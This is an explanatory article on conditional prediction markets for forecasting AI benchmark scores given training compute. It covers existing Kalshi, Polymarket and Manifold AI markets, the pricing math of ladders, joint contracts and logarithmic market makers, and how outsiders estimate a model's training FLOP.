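# Conditional prediction markets for forecasting AI capabilities and evaluation outcomes

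## What these markets are and why people want them

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Kalshi, a US exchange, lists contracts on subjects ranging from football to interest rates. Its standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, amid rumours about President Trump's health, the odds on Kalshi of Vice President JD Vance taking office by the end of the year rose to 15%. At that price, Fortune explained, a customer who wagered $15 would collect $100 if Vance took office by then.

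People read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance because traders who disagree with it can expect to profit by trading, which moves the price toward their own estimates. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 15 cents on every contract bought at 15 cents, and buying pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 5% expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price down. Trading slows when nobody sees enough profit left, and the price is then a rough average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each will put behind them. Fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and having money tied up for a year can all keep the price some points away from anyone's actual estimate.

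People have long hoped that such prices would help even those who never place a bet. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) traces this hope to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge better than a central planner can, and to the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in 2000 that markets should judge whether policies deliver what their backers promise. According to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020), prediction markets have done at least as well as the alternatives in politics, business, disease surveillance and entertainment, though they often have too few traders.

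A conditional contract adds a second event, the condition, and bettors get their stakes back if it doesn't happen. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger dynomight, gives the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. One person bets $9 that emissions will rise, against another person's $1 that they will fall. Ten years later, if the treaty has become law, the first bettor wins the $1 if emissions rose and loses the $9 if they fell. If the treaty never became law, both get their money back. The bettors only have to estimate what emissions would do if the treaty passed, not how likely it is to pass, so odds that settle at nine to one suggest a 90% chance of rising emissions if it passes. The odds don't establish that the treaty would *cause* the rise, which anyone who wants to act on the price needs to know.

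Bets on combinations of events are already a huge business, but the refund is unusual. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's trading volume for the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, of which about $68 billion involved parlays. A parlay is a joint contract, which pays only if every event in it happens; otherwise the bettor loses the stake. A joint contract on "the treaty passes and emissions rise" could trade at five cents because nobody expects the treaty to pass, so reading that price as a forecast of emissions would be badly misleading.

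### What the forecast is for

If a conditional market's condition is a training run and its outcome is a test score, the price is a forecast of what an AI model of a given size will be able to do. The forecast is available before anyone has paid to train the model.

A laboratory would want that forecast when deciding whether to go ahead. Anthropic faced such a decision in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model over worries about safety and about AI systems improving themselves, according to an Ars Technica story listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A regulator writing rules based on model size needs some idea of which sizes bring which abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how to forecast capabilities from inputs such as compute and time, and whether restrictions on compute would be enough if current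 trends continue. An insurer covering a developer against damage done by its models has perhaps the hardest job, because it must set a premium for a product that does not exist yet and has no claims history.

People who want these forecasts can already extrapolate from the scores of past models. The argument for adding a market is that someone with good reason to think the extrapolation is wrong can earn money by betting against it, and the bet moves a price that everyone else can see.

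### Training compute, benchmarks and resolution

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a chip's speed in operations per second. According to the background notes to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), most of the largest known models used more than 10^25 FLOP, and some recent ones used more than 10^26. The largest as of September 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26. Developers often don't disclose the true figure, so most of these numbers are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Compute appeals to forecasters because a developer can choose it in advance and it accounts for much of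 the cost of training, whereas nobody knows the model's abilities until the run is over.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents a demanding benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Some organisations combine many tests into one number. The main index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses nine evaluations, several of them in a second or fourth version, and the same page lists older versions under "legacy". Arena, the leaderboard used for most AI betting, relies on users' votes between two models' responses rather than fixed answers. The site converts these votes into a rating, so an Arena score measures how a model compares with its rivals according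 to the people who choose to vote.

Resolution is the official decision on what happened, which settles the bets. The rules name a resolution source, which is the page or body used to determine the outcome, and are written to cover awkward cases where possible. Under Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, the terms for one family of Arena contracts, the exchange checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time each day and ignores any revision made after the contract expires. Such details can determine who gets paid. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders have coined a rude word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Two exchanges can also settle the same event differently. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that when Cardi B danced on stage at the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival,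 ruled that this was a "performance", while Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds. Claims about a secretive company's computing budget can cause similar disputes.

### What exists near the end of 2026

Most real-money betting on AI is about which model will top Arena's text leaderboard at the end of the month. Polymarket traders bet on which company will have the top model, while Kalshi traders bet on a particular model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), which takes its figures from the platforms' own data feeds, puts Polymarket's volume on this question at about $29 million for January 2026 and $4.2 million for October. Kalshi's October volume was under $100,000. Polymarket's October market resolved to Google. On Kalshi, every October contract paid nothing because the exchange had listed only three models and none of them finished first.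 The same thing had happened on Kalshi in July and September.

Kalshi's company-level market on another benchmark, LiveBench's coding average, has a similar problem. All nine listed contracts pay nothing if a company outside the list leads when the exchange checks on 31 December, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A conditional contract would return the stakes then. The same article also offers a reason not to treat any one of these prices as definitive. In late August, traders were bidding close to sixty cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35.0% and put OpenAI slightly ahead, at 36.7%.

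To forecast how good the winning model will be, and not just who will win, both exchanges run threshold ladders, which are sets of yes-or-no contracts on the same score at rising cut-offs. A February 2026 copy of Kalshi's ladder, on Solflare's *AI capability growth this year?*, shows a 99% chance that some model would reach an Arena score of 1500 before 2027, 79% for 1550 and 43% for 1600. (The leading model stood at 1,539 on 24 November, according to DeFi Rate.) Polymarket's version, *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, had drawn 378 traders and about $89,000 by May. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* is closer to what a laboratory or regulator would want. It concerns a test of hard mathematics, relies mainly on Epoch AI for the result, and had 189 traders and $58,279 in volume by June. These contracts supply the outcome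 half of a conditional forecast, with a score, a deadline and a named source, but they don't specify the size of the model that must reach the score.

In a survey for Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus finds the AI markets too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation, partly because weekly contests are too short to inform a decision and partly because Arena relies on votes instead of objective task scores. The criticism seems right for those contests. It is less fair to the FrontierMath contract, which covers a whole year and uses an objective test, though hardly anybody trades it.

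Metaculus is not a market, since its forecasters submit probabilities and stake no money, but it does publish conditional pairs, in which forecasters answer the same question twice, once supposing that an event happens and once supposing that it does not. In one pair, 28 people estimated the chance of a pause in training over a dangerous capability, with and without a language model first passing a test of autonomy. The same format could use training compute as the condition. Demand seems to be the weak point, because according to Asterisk the people who might use such forecasts have not taken them up. A different kind of Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, links compute to a later surge in gross world product. Its eight forecasters arrived at 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP for the largest training run before that year, but the top of their range is more than ten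 billion times the bottom, which is too wide to be much use to a finance department.

Manifold, a play-money site where anyone can open a question, has the most markets on compute. In April 2025 its users gave a 9% chance that some model would use more than 10^28 FLOP in training before 2026, a figure shown beside the market *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*. Other markets cover a Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP and the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure. *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* lists a run above 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the solution of an open mathematical problem as separate entries, so a reader can find a price for each but can't tell how the second depends on the first.

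Traders in one Manifold market bet on how much compute went into the first model to fall under ASL-3, a tier of strict safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy. This reverses the question people want answered, which is what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce. In November 2025 the market's creator decided that Claude Opus 4.5 qualified, but the market could not resolve until there was a credible report of the model's FLOP count.

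The RAND Forecasting Initiative question is only about compute, specifically whether a US entity, or a non-US one, will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. METR (2025) reports a survey of how experts and skilled amateur forecasters revised their expectations of faster AI progress when asked to assume certain evaluation results. Here too, the test score is the condition rather than the outcome being forecast.

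The necessary parts exist on different sites, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have combined them into a market, in real or play money, on an evaluation score conditional on a model reaching a given amount of training compute. Astral Codex Ten offers a plausible reason. The questions worth answering tend to be long-term, conditional or hard to resolve, and an exchange can make its money on sport without them. A market on evaluation scores conditional on compute would have all three difficulties.

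### An example question

An invented question, with an invented benchmark, can stand in for the missing contract:

> If a model trained with at least 10^28 FLOP is released by the end of 2027, what will be the highest verified score on benchmark B by then?

The condition is the release of such a model, and the outcome is the score, a percentage between 0 and 100. Because the score is a number, the natural instrument is a scalar contract, which might pay one cent for each percentage point. If no developer releases a model of that size in time, all traders get their stakes back.

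The threshold is twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. RAND's notes cite research that found training compute doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2022, but more slowly for the largest models. At the six-month pace, a twentyfold increase from September 2025 would take about 26 months, until November 2027. A modest slowdown would delay the first model to reach the threshold past the deadline and cancel every bet.

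## How a contract prices an expected score

Suppose a trader pays 54 cents for one of the example contracts, which pays one cent per percentage point. If a model above 10^28 FLOP appears in time and the score is 63, the trader gains 9 cents. If no such model appears, the trader gets the 54 cents back. The seller takes the opposite position, receiving 54 cents and owing the score in cents, and has to lock up another 46 cents in case the score is 100.

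Write C for the condition and S for the score. The buyer's profit is S minus the price when C happens and zero when it doesn't, so the average over everything the buyer thinks might happen is

> expected profit = P(C) × (E[S | C] − price)

Here P(C) is the buyer's probability that the condition will be met, and E[S | C] is the average score the buyer expects if it is. The expected profit is zero when the price equals E[S | C]. P(C) multiplies the whole bracket, so a low value shrinks the expected profit without changing its sign. A trader who expects a score of 59 if the condition is met should therefore buy below 59 cents and sell above it, however likely a model of that size seems.

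P(C) affects how much effort is worth putting into a trade. At a price of 54 cents, a trader who expects 59 stands to gain an average of 2 cents per contract if P(C) is 0.40, but only a quarter of a cent if it is 0.05, which would not pay for much research.

The expectation also covers only futures in which somebody builds and releases the model. A trader may think developers will pay for such a large training run only if smaller models have done well. That trader should bid more as a result, which is one reason the price can differ from the effect of the compute itself.

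### Risk and waiting

The formula assumes that traders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit, and that waiting costs them nothing. In practice, the cost of waiting pushes bids below E[S | C], most of all when the condition is unlikely.

Risk can push the price above or below the expected score. Suppose that, if C happens, scores of 40 and 80 are equally likely, so the expected score is 60. An investor with shares in an AI developer will be richer if the score is 80, so an extra dollar will matter less then. If the investor values that dollar at 80% of a dollar in the low-score case, the break-even price solves (40 − p) + 0.8 × (80 − p) = 0, which gives 57.8 cents. A translator who expects to lose work to better models might instead value a dollar in the high-score case at 1.25 times a dollar in the low-score case. The translator would then pay up to 62.2 cents,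 partly because the contract insures against the lost work.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, concedes that risk aversion and needs that vary with the outcome can, in theory, make it hard to infer what people know from their estimates. He adds that practitioners do not usually regard either as a big problem, and that paying in lottery tickets can deal with risk aversion if necessary. This view may be a little optimistic for AI, where many of the people who know most about future scores also own shares in the companies that will produce them. Still, the errors in the example are about two points each, in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel out in a market with both kinds of trader.

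### From a threshold ladder to an average

A threshold ladder can replace a scalar contract. A contract that pays one cent per point is equivalent to a bundle of a hundred contracts that each pay one cent, the first if the score is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on up to 100. If the score is 63, only the first 63 contracts pay. The fair price of the bundle, in cents, is therefore the sum of the probabilities of reaching each point. The expected score is the area under the curve when those probabilities are plotted against the score.

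A real ladder has only a few rungs. Suppose four refundable contracts on benchmark B trade at these prices:

| Score of at least | Price if C happens |
|---|---|
| 20 | $0.95 |
| 40 | $0.80 |
| 60 | $0.50 |
| 80 | $0.20 |

The differences between neighbouring prices give the chance of each range. There is a 5% chance of a score below 20, 15% for 20 to 40, 30% for 40 to 60, another 30% for 60 to 80, and 20% for 80 or more. If scores are spread evenly within each range, each range can be represented by its midpoint:

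> 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 90 = 59

People call this the trapezoid estimate because joining the points on the graph with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same answer.

The even spread is a guess. The prices alone only place the average between 49, if every score fell at the bottom of its range, and 69, if every score fell at the top. When thresholds are evenly spaced, the gap between these bounds equals the spacing, so setting thresholds every 10 points instead of every 20 would halve it. But the same traders would then have more contract prices to keep consistent with one another.

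The ladder gives only an approximate average, but it also shows the shape of the forecast. Readers can see directly that the median is 60 and that there is a one-in-five chance of a score above 80, which a regulator may care about more than the average. Economists already use Kalshi's contracts on official statistics in this way. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) turns the exchange's threshold prices into hourly probability distributions, keeping only the hours with enough active contracts to separate at least three ranges. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares the exchange's forecasts with surveys and with forecasts from other markets, and lists Kalshi's rich distributions among its advantages for policymakers.

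The average is also not very sensitive to small pricing errors. Each rung in the example stands for a 20-point stretch of the scale, so a price that is one cent too high adds only 0.2 points. Systematic errors at the two ends would distort the shape of the distribution more. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that, across more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, cheap ones win far less often than buyers need to break even after fees, while expensive ones win somewhat more often than their prices imply. Suppose, then, that the top rung should be at 0.17 rather than 0.20, and the bottom one at 0.97 rather than 0.95. The first correction lowers the average by 0.6 points and the second raises it by 0.4, a net change of only 0.2. But the original price overstated the chance of a very high score by nearly a fifth, which would matter for a safety plan based on that number.

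### Reading Kalshi's ladder

Kalshi's annual Arena ladder is an example of one that ends at too low a score. In February 2026, its prices were 99%, 79% and 43% for scores of 1500, 1550 and 1600. The median still lies between 1550 and 1600, and a straight line between those two prices crosses 50% at about 1590.

The contracts don't determine the mean, because traders put a 43% chance on a score of 1600 or more and no contract shows how that 43% is distributed. The midpoint method gives a mean of about 1584 if those scores average 1620, and about 1618 if they average 1700. Unlike a percentage score, an Arena rating has no natural maximum that would limit this average.

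The mean depends less on the guess for the top group in a later, shorter ladder. PredictMarketCap (2026) lists Kalshi's prices on 28 March for the highest score before July: 62% for at least 1525, 25% for at least 1550, 16% for at least 1575 and 9% for at least 1600. The 1500 contract had paid out two days earlier. The median is about 1533. Because only 9% of the probability is at 1600 or above, the same two guesses for the top group, 1620 and 1700, give means of 1541 and 1548, a difference of 7 points instead of 34. An exchange that wants an expected score should keep adding rungs until the highest one is cheap, even though the cheapest contracts have the least trustworthy prices.

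The alternative is a scalar contract with a floor and a cap. It might pay nothing for a score of 1500 or below, half a cent for each point above 1500, and at most a dollar, reached at 1700. Its price would give the average score, with anything below 1500 counted as 1500 and anything above 1700 counted as 1700.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1527 on 23 November. DeFi Rate's figure for the next day was 1539. The two may differ because Arena can adjust its ratings for the style of the answers. Kalshi's contract uses the unadjusted ratings, according to Solflare's copy of the rules. On either figure, the leader was still short of 1550 with five weeks to go, although traders in February had given that rung a 79% chance. Events with a 79% chance fail about one time in five, so this is weak evidence against the market, but the February median of 1590 now looks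 much too high.

### Joint contracts

An exchange may not offer refunds at all. It can still produce a conditional forecast if it lists two ordinary contracts, one that pays $1 if C happens and a joint contract that pays one cent per point if C happens and nothing otherwise. The fair price of the joint contract is P(C) × E[S | C]. If it trades at $0.236 and the contract on C trades at $0.40, then

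> E[S | C] = 0.236 ÷ 0.40 = 0.59

or 59 points.

A trader can also use these two contracts to build the refund. The trader buys one joint contract for 23.6 cents and sells 0.59 of a contract on C at 40 cents per contract, which brings in 23.6 cents, so the trade requires no money upfront apart from any collateral. If C happens, the trader receives the score and pays out 59 cents. If it doesn't, both contracts expire worthless. Buying a refundable contract at 59 cents gives the same results. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, illustrates the idea with a war and a movement of troops. The chance of war if the troops move is the rate at which people will exchange "$1 if the troops move" for "$1 if the troops move and there is a war".

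The less likely the condition, the more this method magnifies an error in the joint price, because it divides that price by P(C). If the joint contract trades one cent too high, at $0.246, the forecast becomes 61.5, which is 2.5 points too high. If P(C) were 0.05, the fair joint price would be $0.0295, and the same one-cent error would give 0.0395 ÷ 0.05 = 0.79, a forecast 20 points too high.

One cent is a realistic error. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026), which uses Kalshi's contracts on economic events, reports that prices change by at least one cent. Buying and immediately selling costs about two cents for contracts near 50 cents, and about five cents for very cheap or very expensive ones. With one-cent steps, the nearest available prices to $0.0295 are two and three cents, which correspond to forecasts of 40 and 60. If the true value may lie anywhere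 within a five-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, the forecast can be off by 50 points in either direction, which makes it too imprecise to be useful. For an unlikely condition, a contract with a built-in refund is therefore far better than a price calculated from joint contracts, because the refund contract's price is already on the scale of the score.

Exchanges may nevertheless find joint contracts easier to offer, since parlays already make up so much of their business.

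Raising the payout is another way to do without refunds. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) consider an organisation that chooses between actions partly at random, with known probabilities. They prove that a joint contract gives traders the right incentives on average if its payout is divided by the probability of the chosen action. With a probability of 0.40, each point would pay 2.5 cents, and the fair price would again be 59 cents. The holder loses all 59 cents if another action is chosen, so returns vary more than with a refund. The scheme also requires knowing the exact probability, which nobody does for an event such as a company finishing a training run.

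### Checking prices against each other

Suppose the exchange also lists a refundable contract on the opposite condition, so that its bets stand only if no model of that size comes out, and an ordinary contract on the highest score by the end of 2027 whatever happens. Either the condition is met or it isn't, so the ordinary price must be the weighted average of the two conditional ones. If the contract for "if C" trades at 59, the one for "if not C" at 44 and P(C) is 0.40, the result is

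> 0.4 × 59 + 0.6 × 44 = 50

If the ordinary contract trades at 47 instead, a trader can make three cents without having any opinion about AI:

| Trade | Profit if C happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ordinary contract at 47 cents | S − 47 | S − 47 |
| Sell the "if C" contract at 59 cents | 59 − S | 0 |
| Sell the "if not C" contract at 44 cents | 0 | 44 − S |
| Sell 0.15 of a "$1 if C" contract at 40 cents | 6 − 15 = −9 | 6 |
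| Total | 3 | 3 |

The score cancels out in both columns, and the last trade evens out what remains. This is arbitrage, a profit that doesn't depend on what happens, and people looking for it should push the four prices back into agreement, but only when the gap is larger than their costs. If each of the three main trades loses a cent to the difference between buying and selling prices, as it would at the mid-range figure for Kalshi's economic contracts, the three-cent profit disappears. The prices should therefore agree only to within a few points, but a gap of ten would be a concern.

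The same equation also gives a missing price. If the overall forecast is 50, the probability of the large model is 0.40 and the forecast with it is 59, then the forecast without it is (50 − 23.6) ÷ 0.6 = 44. In an example dynomight describes from a Manifold-style play-money market, bettors gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. There was no market on a launch without a no-fly zone, but the separate markets on a launch and on a declaration implied a probability of 5.4%.

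### A market maker that always quotes a price

All of this assumes that somebody is willing to trade. That is a strong assumption for conditional contracts, because the number of possible pairs of events grows roughly with the square of the number of events, and traders have to choose the same pair at the same time. Hanson's 2003 paper describes an extreme case in which one person has information about an event and everyone else knows they have none. Nobody will take the other side of that person's bet, so no trade reveals the information. An engineer who has seen the early results of a training run might be in that position.

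Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and whose losses a sponsor agrees to cover. It grew out of scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a single forecaster according to how accurate the forecast was. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Hanson let people take turns. Anyone may change the current forecast, and is then paid for the improvement on the previous one:

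> payment = b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred and b is an amount of money chosen by the sponsor. If the change made the forecast worse, the payment is negative and the trader owes it.

In a conditional market on whether the score will be at least 60, with b set at $100 and an opening price of 50%, a trader who believes the chance is 60% moves the price to 60%. If the score is at least 60, the trader gains 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or $18.23. If it is lower, the trader loses $22.31, because the trade cut the market's probability of a lower score from 0.5 to 0.4. By the trader's own estimate, the average gain is about $2 if the market's condition is met. Moving the price to 55% or 65% would give a smaller average gain, so a risk-neutral trader does best by reporting an honest estimate.

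To the trader, this can look like ordinary buying. The program keeps count of how many contracts it has sold on each outcome, q₁ to qₙ, and sets the price of outcome i at

> price of i = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices always add up to $1, so buying a contract raises its price and lowers all the others. In the example, the trader buys 40.5 contracts on "at least 60". The first costs 50 cents and the last nearly 60. The trader pays $22.31 in total and loses all of it if the score is below 60.

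The value of b determines how quickly prices move, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) explains, and how much the sponsor can lose. Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% would have cost a trader $2.23 with b at $10 and $2,231 with b at $10,000. If the program starts with equal prices on n outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln n, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states. With b at $100, that is $69 for two outcomes and $161 for the five score ranges of the earlier ladder. The number of traders doesn't affect this limit, because each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last.

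Equal opening prices are rarely sensible if the sponsor already has an opinion. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the sponsor's expected loss is lowest when the program opens at the sponsor's own probabilities. Opening at 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% for the five ranges would cost at most $148 on average, if those probabilities are right. However, unequal opening prices raise the worst-case loss. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing parlays, gives the operator's loss as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the winning outcome's closing price to its opening price. If the score falls below 20 and traders have predicted it, the loss is 100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.05), or about $300.

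In a market with refunds, the sponsor pays nothing if the condition fails, because the program cancels every trade. A laboratory could therefore offer a fairly generous subsidy on an unlikely condition without expecting to spend much, but traders will also factor the low chance of a payout into their expected gains.

### Changing one forecast and leaving the others alone

Hanson's combinatorial design uses a single program for all combinations of events. The program holds a probability for every combination and calculates any other price from those probabilities. If each contract had a separate program, traders would have to correct the inconsistencies between their prices.

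In the simplest version there are three cases: the large model appears and scores at least 60, it appears and the best score is lower, or it doesn't appear. Let their probabilities be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. A trader who thinks a score of at least 60 has a 60% chance if the model appears, and who has no opinion about whether it will, changes them to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.60. With b at $100, the payment formula gives

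| Case | Change in probability | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| C happens, score at least 60 | 0.20 → 0.24 | $18.23 |
| C happens, score below 60 | 0.20 → 0.16 | −$22.31 |
| C doesn't happen | 0.60 → 0.60 | $0 |

The profits in the first two rows are the same as in the separate conditional market, and the last row is the refund. The refund needs no special rule because the payment depends only on the probability of the case that occurred, and the trader did not change the probability of the third case.

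Hanson (2007) proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on an event given some condition never changes the probability of the condition, and that with three or more cases no other rule has this property. The quadratic rule, an older alternative from weather forecasting, also depends on how the probabilities are spread over the cases that didn't occur. Under that rule, with the same b, the trader above would lose 32 cents if the model never appeared, despite having expressed no view on whether it would. To get a full refund in that case, the trader would have to shift P(C).

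The same bet raises the probabilities of the two upper score ranges, given C, by a fifth and lowers those of the other three by a fifth. The expected score if the model appears rises from 59 to 62.8, while P(C) stays at 0.40 and the forecast without the model stays at 44. The program computes the forecast for the highest score overall from the same table, so it rises to 51.5 at once and the four prices allow no arbitrage.

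The additional forecasts do not increase the sponsor's maximum loss. With equal opening prices, a program for the two possibilities for C can lose at most b × ln 2, and one for the five score ranges can lose at most b × ln 5. A single program for all ten combinations can lose at most b × ln 10, which is the sum of those two amounts. Hanson shows more generally that covering the combinations costs the sponsor no more on average than covering each question separately.

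The main limit is computation, because each added question multiplies the number of combinations. In 2003 Hanson thought that a program could compute exact prices for a dozen or so questions with a handful of answers each, but would need to approximate beyond about a billion combinations. Approximation is risky because a trader who notices a consistent error in the prices can repeatedly profit from it at the sponsor's expense. A market on AI evaluations can stay well below this limit. For example, one question about compute and ten about benchmarks, with five possible answers each, make about 49 million combinations.

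People have built such systems on a useful scale. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a 2016 slide deck by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA. DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and was designed for ten times as many questions and users.

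### From one threshold to a curve

A single threshold lumps together a model that barely passes 10^28 FLOP and one that is ten times larger. If the exchange divides training compute into bands instead, the largest model released by the end of 2027 must fall into exactly one of them, and each band can have its own expected score. The following prices are invented, but they agree with the example so far:

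| Training compute of the largest model released (FLOP) | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^27 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 | 0.20 | 42 |
| 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.30 | 48 |
| 10^28 to 3 × 10^28 | 0.30 | 57 |
| 3 × 10^28 or more | 0.10 | 65 |

The probability-weighted average of the expected scores is 44 for the first three rows, 59 for the last two and 50 for all five. Plotting the right-hand column against compute on a logarithmic scale gives a curve, which a laboratory can use to look up the expected score for a run of a given size. The curve shows the scores traders expect to see alongside each amount of compute, but not necessarily how much extra compute would raise the score. If the prices come from joint contracts, the curve is least reliable at its ends, because a one-cent error moves the expected score by ten points when the probability is 0.10.

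Sharp boundaries between bands cause another problem because most figures for training compute are estimates. If Epoch AI put a model at 9 × 10^27 FLOP and later revised that to 1.1 × 10^28, every bet on the lower band would be cancelled and every bet on the higher one would stand. Hanson's 2003 paper offers a remedy, which he calls "sawtooth" assets. The exchange picks points on the scale, say 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29, and lists a contract for each. A contract pays the full dollar if the largest model is exactly at its point, and less the further away the model is, reaching zero at the next point. A model at 3 × 10^27, about halfway between the first two points on a logarithmic scale, would pay 52 cents on the first contract and 48 on the second. With these contracts, the revision from 9 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 would change the payout of the 10^28 contract from 95 cents to 96.

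Traders can then bet on the score given a model "near 10^28", and the price is an average that gives most weight to models close to that size. The exchange can add new points while the market is running, which helps because the largest models keep growing, but each new point may raise the sponsor's expected cost.

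## Defining the condition: how much compute a model was trained with

The prices in the last section are based on the assumption that someone can say how much compute was used to train a model, but for most leading models only the developer knows.

Outsiders have two main ways of working it out, both set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So, for each pass through the data,

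> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

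> training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, so the estimate is between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The count of operations falls within that range and implies a utilisation of about 35%.

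The two methods agree because Meta published the inputs. They work less well for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its graded answers. The model spends much of this stage writing answers, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, against 15–35% for earlier training on the same chips. Someone who knows only the total chip-hours and applies the higher rate to all of them will overestimate the compute.

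The FLOP count also depends on the numerical precision used in training. Many chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can double its FLOP count without using more hardware.

### When developers disclose little

Epoch AI rates its estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, and says how far the true figure may lie from each with 90% confidence. A question writer can turn these ranges into the chance of settling a bet wrongly. Suppose Epoch AI puts a model at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, twice the threshold in the example question. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model really passed the threshold is:

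| Rating | 90% range | Chance of at least 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 85% |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 69% |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 63% |

The bottom row is not much better than a coin toss, for a model that seems to have cleared the bar twice over.

Such cases are common. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identifies 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might be above it. Some of the 33 have no compute figure. OpenAI's o3 is on the list because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough hardware.

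Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far from the truth. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. He said most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took far less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates from chip counts and prices, replied there that an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series now looked too high. Nesov now guesses that training used half as much hardware, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

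When Epoch AI has neither a token count nor chip-hours, it sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. In a check on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times its actual compute.

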